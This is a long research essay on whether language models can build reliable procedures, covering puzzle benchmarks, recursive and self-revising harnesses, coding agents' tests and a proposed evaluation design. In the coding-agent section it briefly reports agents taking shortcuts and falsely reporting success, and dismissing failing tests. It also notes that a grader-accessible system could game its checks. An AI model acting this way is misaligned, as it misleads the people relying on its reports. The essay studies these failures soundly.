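In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Towers of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the moves.

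On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Towers of Hanoi, this happened at around seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the Hanoi failures embarrassing because code that solves the puzzle is free online.

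One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. The limit therefore can't explain failures at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. When Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, the model still began to fail at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the one-pass test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached the limit.

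Models' reluctance to work through long solutions explains more. Lawrence Chan reran part of the Apple experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that working through the moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote out a wrong list of moves without any reasoning. This accounts for the shorter reasoning on larger puzzles. It may also explain why Claude's first error in the original experiment came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If errors occurred randomly at a constant rate, the first would not come sooner on average in a larger puzzle, and MAKER's error rates barely depended on puzzle size.

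The River Crossing experiment wrongly counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases and pointed out that most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

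Lawsen also changed the prompt to ask for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the list of moves itself. Several models got this right nearly every time in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran few trials. Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen had intended it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. But the claim that models can write these programs is not really in dispute, because Shojaee and colleagues say that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

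The Apple experiment showed that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably execute a few hundred moves in one pass, even when given the algorithm. To get through 255 moves half the time without correcting errors, a model needs a step accuracy of 99.7%. The replies showed that the models could write down a far better procedure. Neither side tested whether a model would choose that procedure, since the Apple experiment forbade programs and the replies requested one. Chan's observation comes closer to such a test. Claude correctly judged that working by hand was a bad idea, but still submitted a wrong answer.

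Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where using software would defeat the purpose of checking whether the student can do the integral. This is a fair defence if the test measures execution, but not if it measures whether models can build procedures.

### Writing a program instead of carrying out the steps

The usual program for the Towers of Hanoi is a few lines long. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it, using the same rule for each smaller stack. With 15 disks, this takes 32,767 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would write out the whole list correctly only about 4% of the time, but if it writes the program instead, it only has to get those few lines right.

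The program is also much easier to test. Anyone can run it with three disks and check the seven moves against the puzzle's rules. A mistake in the program will probably show up there, because it uses the same procedure at every size. Seven correct moves written by hand are very little evidence that the twenty-thousandth will be correct, because each move is a separate chance to make a mistake. But if nobody tests the program, a mistake in it will spoil every run in the same way.

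A case study in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) illustrates the difference that testing makes. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini were given a Python interpreter and asked to solve River Crossing. With up to five pairs, both models typically wrote an exhaustive search and found a correct answer. With 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, such a search takes too long, and both models started with a strategy that doesn't work. GPT-4o ran it and submitted an invalid solution. o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed, then switched algorithms and tested the new one before answering. Without Python, o4-mini had declared some solvable versions logically impossible.

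This is one comparison between two old models. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) has somewhat more data. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved none of 30 logic puzzles in a single answer, but 30% when it could work in many rounds and check as it went. With extended thinking, the gain was much smaller, from 28.6% to 33.3% on 84 puzzles, perhaps because the model's reasoning already included some of the same checking.

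### Models that choose how to split a task

Ordinary code can't do every step. Classifying thousands of questions by topic, for example, requires understanding them. But a model can write a program that handles the bookkeeping and calls a model for each piece that needs judgment.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness that stores a long input in a Python session and shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect the input, split it, send the parts to further model calls and combine the replies. On a test that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token input, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. In the harness it scored 58, and 76 when the calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep.

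The model chose where to split, how many calls to make and how to join the results. People set the Python session, the depth limit, the smaller model that answered GPT-5's calls, and a prompt with several worked examples of splitting. Even examples unrelated to the task improved both the first split and the final score. Qwen3-Coder also needed a warning about cost, because without it the model made thousands of calls for basic tasks. The prompt suggests ways to divide and combine, but no ways to vote on answers or check them.

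Another experiment came close to separating building a procedure from following one. GPT-5.2 attempted long problems made of interdependent parts under three conditions. It answered directly, used the recursive harness and chose its own way to split the problem, or used the harness with hints about how to split it.

| Subject | Direct answer | Own split | Split with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
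| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| All subjects | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In chess and chemistry, GPT-5.2's own procedure did nearly as well as the one with hints. In mathematics and computer science, its own procedure did far worse than answering directly. The one with hints did better than answering directly, so the model could follow a workable procedure for these subjects but usually didn't come up with one. The overall score of 50.6% doesn't show this difference between subjects. Zhang and colleagues report only average scores, so we can't tell whether the 1% failure rate in chess comes from occasional slips or from one problem that the model always gets wrong.

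### Models that revise their own harness

People still design most harnesses by hand, according to the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), and a harness tuned for programming contests may fail at repairing a large codebase. Several research groups now have a model redesign the harness. *EMHO* (2026), a paper on harnesses for embodied agents such as robots, reviews two earlier systems of this kind. Meta-Harness searches for better harness code using the code, run records and scores of earlier attempts. Self-Harness looks for a particular model's weaknesses and checks each change against earlier results before keeping it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) goes further and lets the optimizer change every part of a coding harness together, with little human guidance about method.

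The instructions in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) show how much people can still decide in such a system. The model has to read failed runs, guess the main cause and add one new mechanism to the best harness so far. The mechanism needs a trigger and an action, and the prompt includes an example: intercept a finished answer, then give the agent feedback and another turn. The model sees which files the correct repair changed, but is not allowed to pass such facts on to the agent. One change in the resulting harness was to submit the sandbox's record of the edited files, so that the agent didn't have to reproduce its edits correctly.

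*BOXBOX* (2026) leaves more to the agent. While working to speed up a program, the agent can pause at any time to review its harness, and it divides a single budget between the two jobs. For instance, it might notice that it keeps making the same series of tool calls and combine them into one tool.

| System | The model chooses | People fix | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How to cut up the input and combine the answers | Python session, example strategies, depth limit | Average score |
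| *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* | One new mechanism per round | Form of the mechanism, practice tasks | Number of tasks solved |
| *BOXBOX* | When to review the harness and what to change | Total budget, default guide to reviewing | Score achieved within the budget |

None of these measures is a failure rate on tasks the system can already do. A harness can raise the number of tasks solved from 60 to 70 in 100 by helping the agent solve harder tasks, while leaving it just as likely to fail on easy ones. A search that rewards the total number solved doesn't particularly favor harnesses that use extra calls to double-check work that is usually right.

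The searches also depend on a score. *EMHO* points out that researchers have mostly studied these methods in coding and command-line work, where failed tests and error messages show what went wrong. The model in these settings improves a procedure using a checker that someone else provided. A system facing a new kind of task would first have to work out how to tell success from failure.

### What coding agents do by default

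*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of the changes coding agents committed to software projects added or modified tests, compared with 13% for other contributors. The agents also relied more on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A test built on mocks can pass even when the real components don't work together.

These counts don't show whether the agent or its user decided to write the tests. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), the experienced programmers Willison, Hashimoto and Steinberger all describe telling their agents to test or verify the work, so in their cases the human makes that decision. The number of tests is also a poor guide to their quality. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), better models write fewer tests, aimed more precisely at what could break.

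Hidden tests are more informative because they show how often the work an agent submits as finished is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turned each of 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects into a chain of 20 requests. An agent handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left after the previous request. It could write and run its own tests, but it did not see the results of the hidden tests.

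The ten agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 95% of requests on average when they received them one at a time. With a step accuracy of 95% and no correction, the formula pⁿ predicts that 36% of 20-request chains would be free of mistakes. Just under 40% were. Including chains that had a mistake along the way but passed every test by the end, agents completed 51%. They therefore recovered in about one in five flawed chains, which is far short of a procedure that keeps errors out.

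Lack of budget doesn't explain this. Each chain allowed unlimited model calls and two hours of tool use, but Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, typically used only about 11 calls per request. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 71% of chains, so an agent that could repeat the work and recognize a good result could have done much better. Repetition probably wouldn't have fixed some of the failures, since all ten agents failed on the same 16% of chains on the first attempt.

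The agents usually stopped when their own tests passed, but passing those tests was weak evidence that the work was correct. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, found that only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. When the researchers compared attempts at the same stage, those that ended with a failing self-test were correct nearly as often as those that ended with a passing one (47.9% against 52.9%). Agents often dismissed a failing result. They also did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its tool calls for testing regardless of whether the previous stage had failed.

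Agents could repair more faults than they found on their own. Cuadron and Gupta added a one-line message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repair. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, though the repairs sometimes broke other things. In a related experiment, the bare message led GPT-5.6 to a repair 30% of the time, and naming the failing tests raised this to 46%. Repeating the bare message took three or four rounds to reach the same rate. Code review by another model could not replace this feedback, because reviewers barely did better than chance.

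Every undetected failure in these chains ended with an agent submitting wrong work as complete, which is different from knowingly cutting a corner. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small repositories in which a tempting shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 runs each, most never reported success after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Twelve runs is a small sample, since an agent that did this 10% of the time would still have a 28% chance of never doing it in 12 runs. But agents that falsely report success seem mostly to believe they have succeeded.

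### Construction or imitation

This evidence could mean that models already build procedures wherever they can check the results. They write programs for work they would do badly by hand, split long inputs, and change plans when a simulation fails. It could also mean that models imitate the habits of software engineers, in which case they will do badly when a task calls for something engineers don't usually do.

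Agents' use of tests fits the second reading. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that the tests agents add are much like those of human developers in the same project, but that agents do less to maintain existing tests. Adding tests is the more visible habit, but their lasting value comes from keeping them up to date and running them after later changes, mainly to catch changes that break something unrelated to the request. This kind of breakage was the most common cause of failure for all but one of the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, and it usually affected the agent's own earlier work.

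There is less evidence about unfamiliar tasks, but two results suggest that models may do poorly on them. GPT-5.2 produced poor splits in mathematics and computer science, although neither subject is obscure. Models also failed to design useful evaluations for METR, a task that requires inventing a check. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes research in which reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by using surface shortcuts, so even success on a problem that looks new may not mean that a model found a general method.

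Imitation would not matter much if the borrowed procedure were good enough, since people also learn from others to check a sum twice. The first reading seems right about splitting work and writing code, which models have done well on several kinds of task, though not all. The second seems more accurate about checking, where agents run tests without finding out how reliably a pass indicates correct work.

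None of these experiments gave an agent a target failure probability, so this judgment concerns only what agents do by default. The agents in the chains didn't know that more requests would follow. To finish 20 requests without a mistake 95% of the time, they would have needed an error rate of about one request in 390, and their instructions gave them no reason to aim for that error rate.

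## Designing a test that separates step accuracy from procedure building

To find out whether a system can build a reliable procedure, an evaluator has to tell it how reliable the result must be and how much work it may do. The evaluator should also determine whether a failure came from inaccurate steps, from not following a procedure or from not having one, which they can do by giving the same system the same kind of task under four conditions.

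| Condition | What the system receives |
|---|---|
| 1. Single pass | The task, with one attempt and no tools or feedback |
| 2. Supplied plan | The list of steps, to carry out one at a time without checks |
| 3. Supplied procedure | A procedure that repeats, checks or votes on steps |
| 4. Own procedure | The goal, a target failure probability, a call budget and tools |

Comparing the single pass with the supplied plan shows how much the system loses by having to work out the steps. The gain from the supplied plan to the supplied procedure shows how well the system carries out error correction that someone else designed. If the gain is small, the system may be ignoring the instructions, or it may be repeating errors that the procedure can't remove.

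The test measures procedure building as the gap between the system's success rate with a supplied procedure and its success rate with its own. A system that succeeds 98% of the time with a supplied procedure and 5% of the time with its own can do the work reliably but hasn't worked out how to organise it. The gap can be negative if the supplied procedure suits the system badly.

Evaluators should measure step accuracy separately, on single steps with correct inputs. Reasoning models complicate the first two conditions because they can check their work before they answer. Evaluators can turn reasoning off or limit its length in those two conditions, and should count the tokens used in all four.

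### What researchers have already tested

Cheng and Ling (2026) provide a good example of the single pass in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*. They collected 8,400 complete plans for 4×4 sliding puzzles, each written in one response without tools or feedback, and controlled how many moves each puzzle needed. Even models that solved every puzzle used moves less efficiently on puzzles that needed more of them.

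The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues supplies the plan, and MAKER supplies the procedure. Zhao and colleagues also supplied the procedure when they tested rollback against a 10% failure target. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) sets much looser targets. It reports a method that kept two kinds of verification error below 25% on four datasets, while neither of the simpler methods did so on any of them.

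The closest published design with several conditions is in Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They gave models mathematics problems with no help, with a list of intermediate goals, or with the goals and their answers, and also tested each goal alone. Qwen3-8B solved 45% of 38 competition problems it had previously failed when it was given the right list of goals. It solved only 13% with a list from a different problem or generic advice to break the problem down, so the content of the plan mattered, not just the longer prompt.

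That experiment counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, which is a poor measure of reliability. On the main set of 354 problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right in 28% of single attempts and gpt-oss-20b in 26%. Yet gpt-oss-20b solved 46% of the problems at least once, while DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 40%. A test of reliability should use the share of attempts that succeed.

*SkillsBench* (2026) comes closest to comparing supplied procedures with self-built ones. Agents attempted 87 tasks with no written procedure, with one prepared by people, or with one written by a model in a separate session. The agent doing the task did not see the reasoning behind the model-written procedure. Across three agent configurations, the procedures prepared by people raised pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while the model-written ones lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

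Models can do much better when a system refines the procedures they write. On the same benchmark, *Skill^∞* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna had a pass rate of 45.5% with no written procedure, 42.9% with unrefined procedures, 56.4% with human ones, and 60.7% with automatically refined ones. A test that allows only one draft would therefore underestimate what a system can build.

No standard benchmark appears to report results for condition 4 against a reliability target. *SkillsBench* measures average pass rates, and the tool-use and navigation metrics that Lassiter and Bent (2026) collect in *Defining AI Agents* are also averages, such as the share of correct tool calls.

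### Two systems with the same step accuracy

Suppose two systems, A and B, each have a step accuracy of 95%. Each must complete a 100-step task with at most a 2% chance of failure, using at most 400 calls. Their errors are independent slips, and each step has one possible wrong answer. When left to organise the work themselves, A does each step once, while B repeats each step until one answer leads by 3 votes.

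| Condition | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Supplied plan | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Supplied procedure, voting to a lead of 3 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Own procedure | 0.6% | 98.6% |

B uses about 333 calls on average. The total typically varies by about 9 calls from run to run, so B almost never reaches the limit of 400. A stops after 100 calls and leaves the rest of its budget unused.

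B's success at one target doesn't show that it can build procedures for others. If the target were 1%, B would need a lead of 4 instead of 3, and about 444 calls. A system that always votes to a lead of 3 may have learned a habit rather than worked out what the target requires. Evaluators should therefore set several targets and check whether the system changes its procedure to suit each one.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives some reason to expect that it won't. Models told about penalties for wrong answers typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, although they were wrong more than 10% of the time. They did this even when declining would have given a better score. Those models could only answer or decline, so the result doesn't show whether newer agents would do extra checking to meet a target.

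### Failure rate against budget

The most informative result is a curve showing how often the system fails at each budget. The table gives two such curves for a 100-step task. Both systems have 95% step accuracy and vote on every step, but one has a blind spot, a random 0.1% of steps where it always gives the same wrong answer.

| Average calls | Lead required | Fails, independent errors | Fails, with blind spot |
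|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 220 | 2 | 24% | 31% |
| 330 | 3 | 1.4% | 11% |
| 440 | 4 | 0.08% | 9.6% |
| No limit | No limit | Approaches 0 | 9.5% |

With independent errors, the failure rate soon falls exponentially. Each extra 110 calls or so makes failure about 19 times rarer, which gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic failure axis. With the blind spot, the failure rate levels off at 9.5%, however large the budget. A single measurement at 220 calls would hardly distinguish the two systems.

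Some curves keep falling, but more slowly than exponentially. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a procedure that accepts an answer only if every check passes. Some errors are harder to detect than others, and these are more likely to pass the early checks, so later checks catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

In Han's example, half the answers are right, each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After one check, 23% of accepted answers are wrong. After five, 4.7% are wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. Once there are many checks, doubling their number cuts the error rate only to about a third. These figures come from a mathematical model, but evaluators can estimate the correlation for a real checker by collecting two verdicts on each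 answer in a set of wrong answers.

A slow decline in the failure rate can also mean that the procedure uses extra calls in the wrong place. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a knockout tournament in which a model compares pairs of candidate answers. Under the paper's assumptions, the failure rate falls exponentially if both the number of candidates and the number of comparisons per pair increase, but only as a power law if the number of candidates increases alone.

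First-attempt accuracy poorly predicts how much accuracy rises with repeated attempts. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, one model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. A larger model solved 14% of six-digit base-7 multiplications on the first attempt but only 84% within 32. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a real procedure would also need a way to recognise the right answer.

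The chart should show how many calls the system used as well as how many it was allowed. If it uses 100 calls whether the limit is 100 or 1,000, its failure rate will stay flat because it isn't trying to correct errors. A blind spot is a different problem, but it may produce a similar curve.

### Longer tasks and less accurate workers

An evaluator can learn more by asking the system to write down its procedure as code or instructions, then testing that fixed procedure on longer tasks. Otherwise, the system might design a new procedure for each length.

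For example, if B's written procedure always votes to a lead of 3, its failure rate should rise from 1.4% at 100 steps to about 14% at 1,000 and 77% at 10,000. This gradual rise means the procedure still works but uses too few votes. A better procedure would include a rule that raises the lead to 4 for 1,000 steps and 5 for 10,000, which would keep the failure rate below 1%. A sudden jump in the failure rate would suggest another problem, such as a growing record that no longer fits in the model's context.

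Having a less accurate worker carry out the steps shows how much of the result came from the procedure. If a worker is right 90% of the time, trying each step once would get all 100 steps right about 0.003% of the time, while repeating each step until one answer leads by 3 votes would do so 87% of the time. A procedure that first measured the worker's accuracy could choose a lead of 4 and raise this to 98.5%.

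Researchers have tried similar transfers with real models. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a harness optimized with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on the GAIA2 benchmark from 30.0% to 35.6%. The benefit depends heavily on the worker. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised coding scores by 17.3 points for GLM-5, 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

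*Doc2Harness* (2026) raises the related objection that when evaluators judge a harness by how well a model completes tasks with it, the score also depends on the model's own ability. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing several worker models and comparing each one's results with and without the procedure.

The worker can also be an ordinary program that does each step correctly except for errors inserted at a chosen rate. Such a program won't misunderstand the instructions, and the evaluator can control the pattern of errors. For example, the evaluator can make the program repeat the same mistake at certain steps to test whether the procedure relies on voting alone.

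### Planted errors

An evaluator can test a procedure's checks directly by changing an intermediate result during a run and recording whether the system notices and repairs it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did this with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Software between the models and their tools introduced one fault per run, such as a timeout or a number wrong by 20 to 60%.

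The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, perhaps partly because the test environments produced genuine errors of their own. Taken at face value, these rates mean that when an agent accepts a plausible result, the odds that the result is right rise by a factor of only about 1.8. Telling agents to check each result did not improve detection.

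Kraishan separately scored how often models noticed faults, changed plan and recovered. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than closely related models without reasoning, but changed plan 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often, so a test that measured only recovery would have missed both differences.

Measuring recovery also requires a baseline from runs without faults. Two such runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a different final state after a fault doesn't prove that the fault caused the difference. Comparisons between procedures are fairer when every procedure uses the same random seeds, as in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026).

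An agent can miss an error because it never looks for evidence or because it ignores evidence it has seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. In one test, an airline tool reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again, but it may tell the customer that the change went through before checking.

In 44 runs, an agent relied on a planted error and evidence against the error appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 runs can show that an agent disregarded evidence it already had. The other 27 still show a weakness in the procedure, because an agent following a good procedure would have looked for the evidence sooner.

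A right final answer doesn't prove that the system caught an error in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that put an error into one step of a model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases. In some other cases it reached the right answer without correcting the written step, so that step can't have determined the answer.

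The result also depends on where the evaluator inserts the error. Changing one of B's votes measures how well B handles its usual errors. The remaining votes will usually outweigh the wrong one, and the failure rate for the whole task rises only from 1.4% to about 1.7%. Changing a result that B has already accepted measures instead whether B could recover from damage to its records. Every later vote then starts from the wrong value, and B will probably never detect the error. B would fail this test although it completes the task 98.6% of the time without interference.

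Tsui found that models corrected the same error less often in their own reply than in a user's message, so evaluators should plant errors where the model's own work would normally appear. They should also collect natural errors, because GPT-6 Astra accepted these at a different rate from planted ones in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

### Other explanations for a score

A system may do well in condition 4 because it remembers a standard algorithm. Evaluators can test this by running the same task in a familiar form and in a version with invented symbols and rules. They have to measure step accuracy again for the invented version, because unfamiliar rules may make each step harder. If the system does much worse on the invented version than on the familiar one when it uses its own procedure, but almost as well when it is given one, it was probably relying on a remembered procedure.

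A system that can write code may solve the whole task without carrying out the individual steps. This should count as a success if the test is meant to measure whether the system can find any reliable method. But when the aim is to measure how it organises unreliable steps, telling it not to use code can reveal too much about the procedure it is supposed to build. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the model not to write code that solved the problem, but the same prompt told it to split the problem into small self-contained steps and pass them to other model calls. A safer design makes the system get every step from an unreliable tool that counts each use, so that code can organise the steps but not replace them.

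This tool also gives every system the same definition of a step. Otherwise, a model that does ten steps per call would seem to need a tenth of the budget of a model that does one step per call. Step size affects other measurements too. Wang and colleagues note that a model is less likely to solve every intermediate goal when the list divides the problem more finely. When they made the lists four times finer, the amount of help they found was needed stayed the same for 85% of problems.

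Changing the harness or budget can affect results as much as changing the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on a set of command-line tasks varied by 20 points or more between harnesses. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing costs at the same success rate for the whole task, and including the cost of checking and of processing saved results.

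Designing a procedure also uses part of the budget. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), agents had 12 turns to write a procedure for a financial task, reload it and apply it. They did worse than agents that received tested procedures, partly because writing used up some of their turns. A smaller follow-up without truncated documents found a small benefit from self-written procedures. Evaluators should therefore report the budget used for design separately. If a system makes 200 calls to design a procedure and 333 to run it on each task, design adds 60% to the calls needed for one task but less than 1% to the calls needed for 100 tasks.

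Prompts can also contain the procedure that the system is supposed to devise. The instructions in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tell the agent to name the subproblems, give its helpers narrow assignments and inspect everything they return. Success with such a prompt is evidence that the agent can follow a procedure. General advice may matter less. One model tested by Wang and colleagues solved 96 of 354 problems with or without generic advice to break problems down, but solved 123 when given a list of goals for the specific problem. In condition 4, the reliability target is a hint to check the work, so evaluators should also run the test without stating a target.

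The system must not have access to the program that grades its final answers. If it can submit answers until the grader accepts one, it has a perfect checker and may need no other error correction. Any checker the system may use should be separate from the grader, and using it should count towards the system's budget. Testers should measure the checker's error rates again for each new model, because *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' mistakes pass fixed checks more often.

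Grading errors can change the result even when the system has no access to the grader. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a group of DeepSeek models scored 7.9 points below a group of Qwen models on mathematics problems when a program marked the answers. When another model reviewed selected answers, the DeepSeek group scored 6 points higher. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of correct runs would make even a perfect procedure's measured failure rate level off at 1%.

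### Suitable tasks

The best tasks have steps that a model occasionally gets wrong, perhaps 1 to 10% of the time. The evaluator should be able to compute the correct result of every step and lengthen the task without making the steps harder. Every step should affect the final answer, and there should be more than one way to detect an error. One suitable task is updating the stock records of an imaginary warehouse from hundreds of short written messages. Each message needs interpretation, so ordinary code can't easily do the whole job. The evaluator knows the correct stock after every message, and the system can check its work by comparing totals or rereading messages.

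Much useful work has no exact answer, so evaluators can measure only part of it. To test a system that reviews contracts, they can insert 50 contradictions into the contracts and count how many the system misses, although this measures only the kinds of contradiction they thought to insert. They can also score the parts of a report with definite answers, such as figures, dates and quotations.

For the remaining parts, the grader's reliability limits what a test can establish. Kraishan's automated judge agreed with a person 85.9% of the time on whether an agent had treated a result as a problem, after a three-way classification was much less consistent. A grader that disagrees with people in 14% of cases can't show whether a system meets a 1% failure target. Several experts can grade the same work independently to measure how much they agree, but evaluators still shouldn't claim more reliability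 than the grading can show.

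## Showing that failures are rare enough

Even with a perfect grader, an evaluator has to run a system many times to show that it rarely fails. Average accuracy, the figure most benchmarks report, doesn't show whether a system fails occasionally on every task or every time on a few. The table compares three hypothetical agents that attempt every task eight times.

| Agent | Average accuracy | Right at least once in 8 runs | Right in all 8 runs |
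|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at random 10% of the time on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Never fails on half the tasks, slips 20% of the time on the rest | 90% | Almost 100% | 58% |
| Always fails on the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers call success in at least one of k runs *pass@k* and success in all k runs *pass^k*. Pass@k is a fair measure when a dependable checker can pick out the right answer, as Lean can for proofs. Pass^k suits an agent that issues refunds, because every wrong refund takes effect. If two agents each average 90%, voting across runs could bring one that fails at random close to 100%, but would leave one that always fails the same tasks at 90%.

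Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in k runs in a row. The unbiased estimate is the chance that k runs drawn at random without replacement from the observed runs are all successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimate for four runs is 70/210, or 33%. Raising 0.8 to the fourth power gives 41%, and this method's estimates are too high on average.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

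*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve reliability metrics in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

| Group | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions, a similar order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | 3 | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
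| Predictability | 3 | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times. Because earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, they used only the other 26.

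Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so an agent that never succeeds at anything is perfectly consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this to separate reliability from capability. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage, because developers can find those tasks and work around them. This is true if someone can identify those tasks in advance. But an agent may score lower when a vote would remove its errors than when it wouldn't.

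Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models were better at matching their confidence to their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many still did worse on reworded instructions.

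The scoring may explain part of the slow progress. If a better model raises an agent's success rate on a hard task from 0% to 70%, the agent's long-run consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.16. The overall score averages consistency with robustness and predictability, so it can stay flat while an agent becomes more useful. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

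They also set the models' sampling temperature to zero where they could, which removes one source of randomness and may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Five runs per task also reveal little about rare failures, since an agent that fails a task 1% of the time will pass all five runs 95% of the time.

### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

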